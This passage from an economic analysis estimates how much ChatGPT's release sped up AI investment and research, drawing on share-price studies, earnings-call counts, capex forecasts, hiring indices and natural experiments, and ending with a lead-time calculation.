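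Janeway and colleagues also describe a study by Goldfarb and Kirsch of 58 technologies over 150 years, only some of which led to speculative bubbles. Bubbles needed uncertainty about what a technology would be worth, a persuasive story about its future and ordinary people able to buy shares. Because the study includes technologies without bubbles, it is a better guide to when bubbles form than a list of famous crashes. It does not show how much the investment sped up later advances. To learn that, researchers would have to list technical advances before knowing what followed, then track the money, staff and results for each over the next ten or twenty years.

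## How the effect of an early advance could be measured

Existing records can already say something about the effect of a single trigger such as ChatGPT. To turn them into a lead, researchers need to know four things:

- how much inputs rise in response to the trigger;
- how much faster research goes when inputs rise;
- how long the rise in inputs lasts;
- T, the wait until another trigger would have had the same effect.

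Spending and hiring data can help estimate the size and length of the response, and capability trends can help estimate how research responds to inputs. T is the hardest to estimate because it depends on an event that never happened.

### Share prices and earnings calls

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, measured how investors reacted to ChatGPT. They had a language model judge whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks. They combined the answers with data on who works where to calculate an exposure score for each of 2,518 listed American companies. From 30 November to 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% over the two weeks.

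The gap opened only after the release and had not closed three months later. It remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies within the same industry and when they left out the technology sector. ChatGPT is therefore a much more likely cause than a general rise in technology shares.

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so these results are good evidence that ChatGPT changed expectations, but not that it sped up AI research. The exposed companies gained because investors thought the companies could save on labour, and most of them do no AI research. A higher share price brings a company no money unless it sells new shares. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do a great deal of AI research, had no listed shares.

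The size of the reaction is some evidence of what investors learned. Suppose they had already expected a chatbot like ChatGPT six months later, and learned from the release only that the savings would start sooner. At a discount rate of 8% a year, getting the savings six months early makes them about 4% more valuable. For that to raise a company's value by 5%, the savings would have to be worth more than the whole company. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about what AI could do, as well as when. But they could have learned the same thing from GPT-4 a few months later.

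Executives also talked more about AI after ChatGPT's release. *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*, a study from the St. Louis Fed (one of the US central bank's regional banks), counted sentences about AI in earnings calls, the quarterly calls listed companies hold with investors. A year after the release, there were more than five times as many, and optimistic sentences outnumbered pessimistic ones by about three to one.

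In *AI Hype or Reality?*, Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2024) at the St. Louis Fed compared the calls with the investment that companies reported in their annual filings. They found no similar rise in spending on capital or research.

That result no longer held when Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, repeated the comparison with data up to the third quarter of 2025. Companies that spoke positively about AI had invested less than others in 2023, relative to the year before, but by 2025 their investment was growing about 25 percentage points faster. The largest companies, the top 1% by assets, accounted for 10 of the 11 percentage points of growth in AI-positive companies' physical investment.

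A study of an early advance therefore has to measure any response two or three years later and weight companies by how much they spend, because an unweighted average over thousands of companies can stay flat while four of them double their budgets. Even then, investment could be causing the positive talk about AI, since a company that has just ordered $50 billion of data centres has good reason to sound positive.

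### Money and hiring

An investment boom speeds up research only if some of the money buys more work. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) found that when venture capital for AI rose in a European country, an index of AI hiring tended to be higher the next year. The estimated effect was 3.60 with a standard error of 1.73, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 7. They found the link only after adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given year, and they did not find it in data on industries.

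They mainly warn about the index itself, which the OECD's AI observatory publishes using LinkedIn data. It is the growth of AI-skilled hiring minus the growth of all hiring. If AI hiring stays flat while all hiring falls by 10%, the index rises by about 10 points. A link between venture capital and the index could therefore mean that investment increased AI hiring, or that other hiring fell in the places where investors were active. Adding more years or countries does not show which explanation is right, because the observatory does not release the two hiring figures separately.

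If it did release them, this problem would disappear, but a strong economy or general excitement about technology could still increase both investment and AI hiring without either causing the other. The index is also unstable. Bertamini and colleagues had two versions, downloaded at different times, which overlapped for 208 combinations of country and year. In at least 81 of these, the value was positive in one version but not in the other.

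They also tested for a change at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using four different designs. Three failed a basic check because the countries they compared were already diverging before the release. The fourth passed, but it measured total employment growth, and it showed no change. In the typical country, the index was negative from 2021 to 2023 and rose sharply in 2024. Part of that rise was a recovery to its 2018–2020 level.

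Counts of people would be more useful than a ratio. LinkedIn, or a company with similar data, could publish how many people took their first job in AI research each month, and what they did before.

### Forecasts made before the trigger

Forecasts of capital expenditure published before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 can serve as estimates of what companies would have spent without it, because the forecasters did not know about it. A researcher would subtract these forecasts from actual spending and remove the effect of higher prices. The remaining gap is meaningful only if it is larger than the usual error in forecasts made equally far ahead.

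The market research firm Dell'Oro Group regularly forecasts worldwide spending on data centres. The January 2022 figure comes from Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Hyperscale data center capex spend to double over next 5 years* (2022). The others come from Dell'Oro Group's *Accelerated Computing Will Generate Market Growth Opportunities* (2022) and *AI Infrastructure Buildouts and Memory Cost Inflation Drove Data Center Capex Higher* (2026).

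| Date of forecast | Expected spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | $350 billion |
| July 2022 | $377 billion |
| June 2026 | more than $1,000 billion |

The forecast was already rising before ChatGPT, and by July 2022 the firm expected "accelerated computing", which includes AI chips, to be a main cause of growth. Even so, spending in 2026 is on course to exceed two and a half times what the firm expected.

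An ordinary forecast revision would explain only part of this gap. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that analysts had raised their estimates of five large companies' spending in 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. Raising the July 2022 forecast by a third would have brought it to about $500 billion, which is still only about half of actual spending.

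The weakness of this design is that the forecasters of 2022 also failed to foresee other advances, such as reasoning models and coding agents, so the gap includes the response to those as well as to ChatGPT. Recent forecast revisions suggest how large those other effects can be. Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* nearly doubled the 2030 forecast that the firm had made in January 2026, long after ChatGPT's release.

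The old forecasts also did not include a later boom, so the comparison can overstate ChatGPT's effect even if every forecast was sensible when it was made.

Comparing forecasts made just before and just after ChatGPT's release would exclude the influence of most later events. If analysts raised their forecasts for 2024 between November 2022 and January 2023, little besides ChatGPT could explain the change. But this method works only if analysts quickly recognize an advance's importance. They may not have done so with ChatGPT, since hyperscaler spending hardly grew for a year after its release.

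Before a future trigger occurs, researchers could ask a panel of forecasters to estimate AI spending in 2030 under two conditions, such as household robots becoming popular in 2027 or in 2028. The difference between the two estimates would be a direct estimate of how a year's delay affects spending. It would still be an opinion, but nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result.

### A comparison group made of other technologies

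Another way to estimate what AI would have done without ChatGPT is to look at what other technologies did. No single technology is a good match, but a weighted mix of several might be. Economists call this a synthetic control, and they would build one for AI as follows:

1. Choose a measure that exists for many technologies, such as venture capital or the number of specialist job adverts.
2. Collect it for AI and for fields such as biotechnology, batteries, quantum computing and robotics, from about 2012 to October 2022.
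3. Find the weights that make the mix follow AI's path as closely as possible over those years. For example, the best mix might be 50% biotechnology, 30% robotics and 20% batteries.
4. Keep the weights fixed and follow the mix after November 2022. The gap between AI and the mix is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat the exercise for each of the other technologies, as if ChatGPT had been a trigger for it. If batteries or biotechnology show gaps as large as AI's, the result could easily be chance.

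The method needs technologies that were growing about as fast as AI before the release. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so a mix cannot grow faster than its fastest member. If AI investment was growing by 30% a year and nothing else by more than 20%, no set of weights will match AI's growth. A variant of the method allows a constant difference between AI and the mix, but their trends must still be the same.

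A more serious weakness is that AI takes money and people from the technologies it is compared with. Suppose AI and its comparison group each receive $20 billion a year, and ChatGPT makes investors move $5 billion from the group to AI. The gap between them is then $10 billion, although AI gained only $5 billion. Researchers could reduce this error by choosing technologies that compete less with AI for investors and staff, but those technologies are also the least similar to AI.

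Rising interest rates also make the effect harder to measure. The US central bank began raising rates from near zero in March 2022 and had taken them above 5% by the middle of 2023. Young companies that depend on outside money suffer most from higher rates, while Google and Microsoft could pay for AI out of their profits. AI spending might therefore have held up better than spending on biotechnology or batteries even without ChatGPT, and a synthetic control estimate would wrongly include that difference in ChatGPT's effect.

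Nvidia's new H100 chip could also explain part of the rise in AI spending. Researchers could separate its effect from ChatGPT's by looking at rental prices for the older A100. If customers were only switching to a better product, demand for the A100 should have weakened once the H100 was available, and its rental price should have fallen. If ChatGPT made companies want more AI computing of every kind, A100 prices should have held steady or risen. Researchers could also compare 2023 with 2020, when Nvidia introduced the A100 but there was no chatbot release like ChatGPT's.

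### Firms and countries with different exposure

A study can compare companies that a trigger affects strongly with companies that it affects little, instead of comparing AI with other technologies. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, did this for Claude Code 2.0, an AI coding agent that Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. They measured the growth of AI agents' use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. For each of about 1,800 listed American companies, they calculated how closely its share price had moved with this growth in the six months before the release. They then kept these exposure scores fixed and compared job adverts before and after the release.

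Before the release, exposed companies posted jobs at about the same pace as others. In the six months afterwards, a company one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73% lower growth in job adverts. Measuring exposure before the release matters because a later score could reflect the company's own response.

In a separate analysis, Borri and colleagues found that companies more exposed to AI use in general later had about 9% higher growth in capital expenditure. This result is not tied to a single release, so it is weaker evidence about what triggers investment. A company's share price can rise with AI use because investors already know that the company plans to build data centres, in which case the exposure score would predict investment that AI's progress did not cause.

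A similar study of ChatGPT could compare companies by how many language-model researchers they employed in October 2022, then track their research spending. The main weakness is that this comparison would miss any effect shared by all the companies. If ChatGPT led Google to spend more, and Google's spending led Meta to do the same, the comparison might show no difference even though both had responded strongly. Hiring can instead make the effect on the field look too large. When a company with many of these researchers hires one from a company with few, the gap between them grows by two, but the total number in the field stays the same.

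Researchers can also compare countries, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT everywhere. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compared 120 countries where it was available with 27 where it was not, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The paper used a simple before-and-after comparison, a synthetic control and a combination of the two. Programmers in countries with ChatGPT uploaded more code, and more people took part.

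The data end in March 2023, so they include only four months with ChatGPT. The countries without access to it were also not a random group. China had strict Covid rules until December 2022, and Russia was at war and under sanctions. A sudden change in access would make the effect easier to isolate. Other researchers have studied one such change, Italy's temporary ban in 2023, by comparing Italian programmers with French and Austrian ones.

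Access to ChatGPT is also a poor measure of exposure in studies of investment, because an investor in Beijing could read about ChatGPT without being able to use it. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examines Chinese companies before and after ChatGPT's release and reports that some talked more about AI than others in their industry while investing relatively less in it, a pattern similar to the early American one. However, China ended its Covid restrictions within weeks of the release, which could also have changed investment.

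Researchers can remove much of this doubt by using dates that companies fixed in advance. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 firms that already used GitHub and reviewed their contracts with it on a regular schedule. When GitHub began selling its AI assistant, Copilot, to large companies in January 2023, a firm with a review that spring could adopt it with little extra paperwork, while a firm with a later review had to wait. The firms had set their schedules before Copilot was on sale, so the dates did not depend on how well each firm was doing. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month.

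Without such a design, researchers could easily have blamed AI for the fall in hiring. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic troubles account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022.

Venture capital could provide a similar test for AI research. Venture firms raise a new fund every few years, mostly on a schedule planned well ahead. When ChatGPT came out in autumn 2022, a firm that had just raised a fund had much more to invest than one that had nearly spent its last. Researchers could compare AI start-ups already backed by each kind of firm, and measure how much more money, computing and staff the first group got and how much more its models improved. This would help to estimate how progress responds to inputs. But it would reveal little about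 the field as a whole if the better-funded start-ups just hired people away from the others.

### Using several triggers

Studying five or ten early advances would be more reliable than studying one, because a single advance can coincide with something else, such as a rise in interest rates or a new chip. Several advances are unlikely to share the same coincidence. Researchers would choose the advances by a rule that doesn't depend on what investors did next, such as including every AI release that reached ten million users within a month. They would then average the changes in companies' spending plans in the weeks around each release, and follow the plans for several years to see how long the changes lasted.

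The effect of an advance is harder to measure this way when investors learn about it gradually, as they did with GPT-4. Eisfeldt and colleagues noticed that shares in exposed companies did unusually well again in early March 2023, just before OpenAI released the model on 14 March. They could not repeat their test, because investors had known for months that GPT-4 was coming, and no single date marks when they learned how good it would be. The second rise is only a hint that GPT-4 could have changed investors' minds without ChatGPT, because by March they had already learned from ChatGPT to watch for such releases.

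DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was a greater surprise. Anyone could download it, and it seemed to need far less computing than its American rivals. Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value in one day because investors thought AI companies might need fewer chips. In China, R1 was evidence that local companies could compete. R1 could therefore have lowered planned spending in the United States and raised it in China, in which case comparing the two countries would be informative.

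A study of R1 would have to compare the plans that Chinese companies had made by December 2024 with their revised plans the following spring. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The company may have decided on much of this before R1. American export controls also limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, so a large increase in spending could have led to only a small increase in computing power.

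The main weakness of using several triggers is that their effects overlap. A data centre that opens in 2025 may be a response to ChatGPT, to GPT-4 or to both. Each trigger also affects the next, because the money that followed ChatGPT helped to pay for later models. Spending plans are better than completed data centres for separating these effects, because companies revise their plans within weeks.

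Repeated triggers are still the best evidence of how long a response lasts. For example, AI chip sales grew more slowly after 2023, which could mean that ChatGPT caused a single jump and later releases kept spending growing. If the typical trigger raised spending growth for only a year or two, ChatGPT's effect on growth would have ended by 2025, and the boom since then would be due more to reasoning models and coding agents.

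### How long the wait would have been

Estimating T requires different evidence, because comparing spending cannot show when a rival would have released a chatbot without ChatGPT. The best sources are plans and systems that existed before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Later release dates are unreliable because ChatGPT changed them. For example, Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, after its "code red", and would probably have waited longer without it.

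GPT-4 is the most reliable candidate for a later trigger, ahead of the unreleased chatbots at Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and then spent about six months testing it. Microsoft was also testing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, before ChatGPT came out.

These systems suggest a T of a few months, but releasing a chatbot does not necessarily set off a boom. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and the start-up Character.AI opened its own chatbot to the public that September, but neither had anything like ChatGPT's effect. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta put its scientific language model Galactica online and withdrew the public version after three days of criticism. Another such failure might have made large companies even more careful.

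T therefore depends on how often companies would have released good chatbots and on how likely each one was to set off a similar boom. If one had come out every three months on average, and each had a one-in-three chance, the average wait would have been nine months. With a one-in-two chance, it would have been six months.

Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. Launch plans, budgets and meeting minutes from autumn 2022 would show which products had a release date and who was delaying the others. Historians could interview the people involved, but memories are less reliable, since few people now like to say they would have waited another year. A researcher could give the documents to several experts, ask each to estimate the chance that a similar boom would have started by March, June or December 2023, and publish the range of their answers.

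### A range for ChatGPT

These pieces are enough for a rough calculation with T(1 − n/n′), the formula for a boom that would otherwise have come later. With spending growth of 70% a year after the trigger, it gives these leads:

| Growth in spending before the trigger | T of 3 months | T of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 2.0 months | 7.9 months |
| 50% a year | 0.7 months | 2.8 months |

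A T of three months roughly fits the case in which GPT-4 would have started the boom. Twelve months fits one in which GPT-4 would have impressed mainly programmers and the large companies would have stayed cautious through most of 2023. Prior growth of 20% is the average for Amazon, Google and Microsoft from 2019 to 2022, and 50% allows for the possibility that spending on AI grew faster than spending on warehouses and ordinary servers. The range is about 3 to 34 weeks, which includes Habryka's guess of 8 to 16 and the upper end of Christiano's 1 to 4.

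Using different spending data changes the results by a month or two. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending rises from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, dips to $154 billion in 2023, and reaches $777 billion in 2026. It grows 28% a year before ChatGPT and 72% a year from 2023, close to the 70% that Epoch AI found. With growth of 28% before and 70% after, a T of 12 months gives a lead of 6.4 months. If the later growth is measured from 2022 instead of the 2023 low, it is 49% a year, and the lead falls to 4.5 months.

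T matters most because the lead is proportional to it. A T of twelve months gives a lead four times as long as a T of three months. Uncertainty about how strongly spending responded matters much less. If spending had grown by 100% a year after the trigger instead of 70%, the longest lead in the table would rise only from 7.9 months to 8.8. How progress responds to inputs affects how soon the lead appears, but not its eventual length. Some uncertainty about T also averages out. With prior growth of 20%, an even chance of 3.5 months or 12 months gives an expected lead of 5.1 months, the same as a T of 7.75 months.

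The length of the response matters more for distant milestones. The formula assumes that fast growth continues. Suppose instead that each boom lasts five years and growth then returns to 20% a year. Once both booms were over, inputs on any date would be the same whether the boom had started early or late. The early path's only remaining advantage would be the extra research already done, and its lead would slowly fade.

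Growth in capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure of growth in research inputs, because some of the money pays for higher prices, ordinary cloud computing and serving AI models to customers. Dell'Oro Group thinks some companies may have brought purchases forward in 2026 to avoid further price rises. Capital expenditure leaves out researchers' pay, and it includes buildings that will not hold working chips for another year.

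Companies define capital expenditure differently. Some include finance leases, under which they pay for equipment over several years, and others do not. Epoch AI therefore had to go back to the companies' filings to build a consistent series.

The largest error probably comes from growth before the trigger. Long before ChatGPT, research spending at the leading laboratories was rising much faster than hyperscaler spending, which makes the lead shorter. If the laboratories' research inputs had been tripling every year and began to quadruple, a T of 12 months would give a lead of about 2.5 months, and a T of 3 months would give less than three weeks. If the inputs just kept tripling, the early release would have gained no time through extra inputs, unless growth would have slowed without it. Annual figures for research computing and research staff at each laboratory since 2019 would show which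 case is closest, but the companies have not published them.
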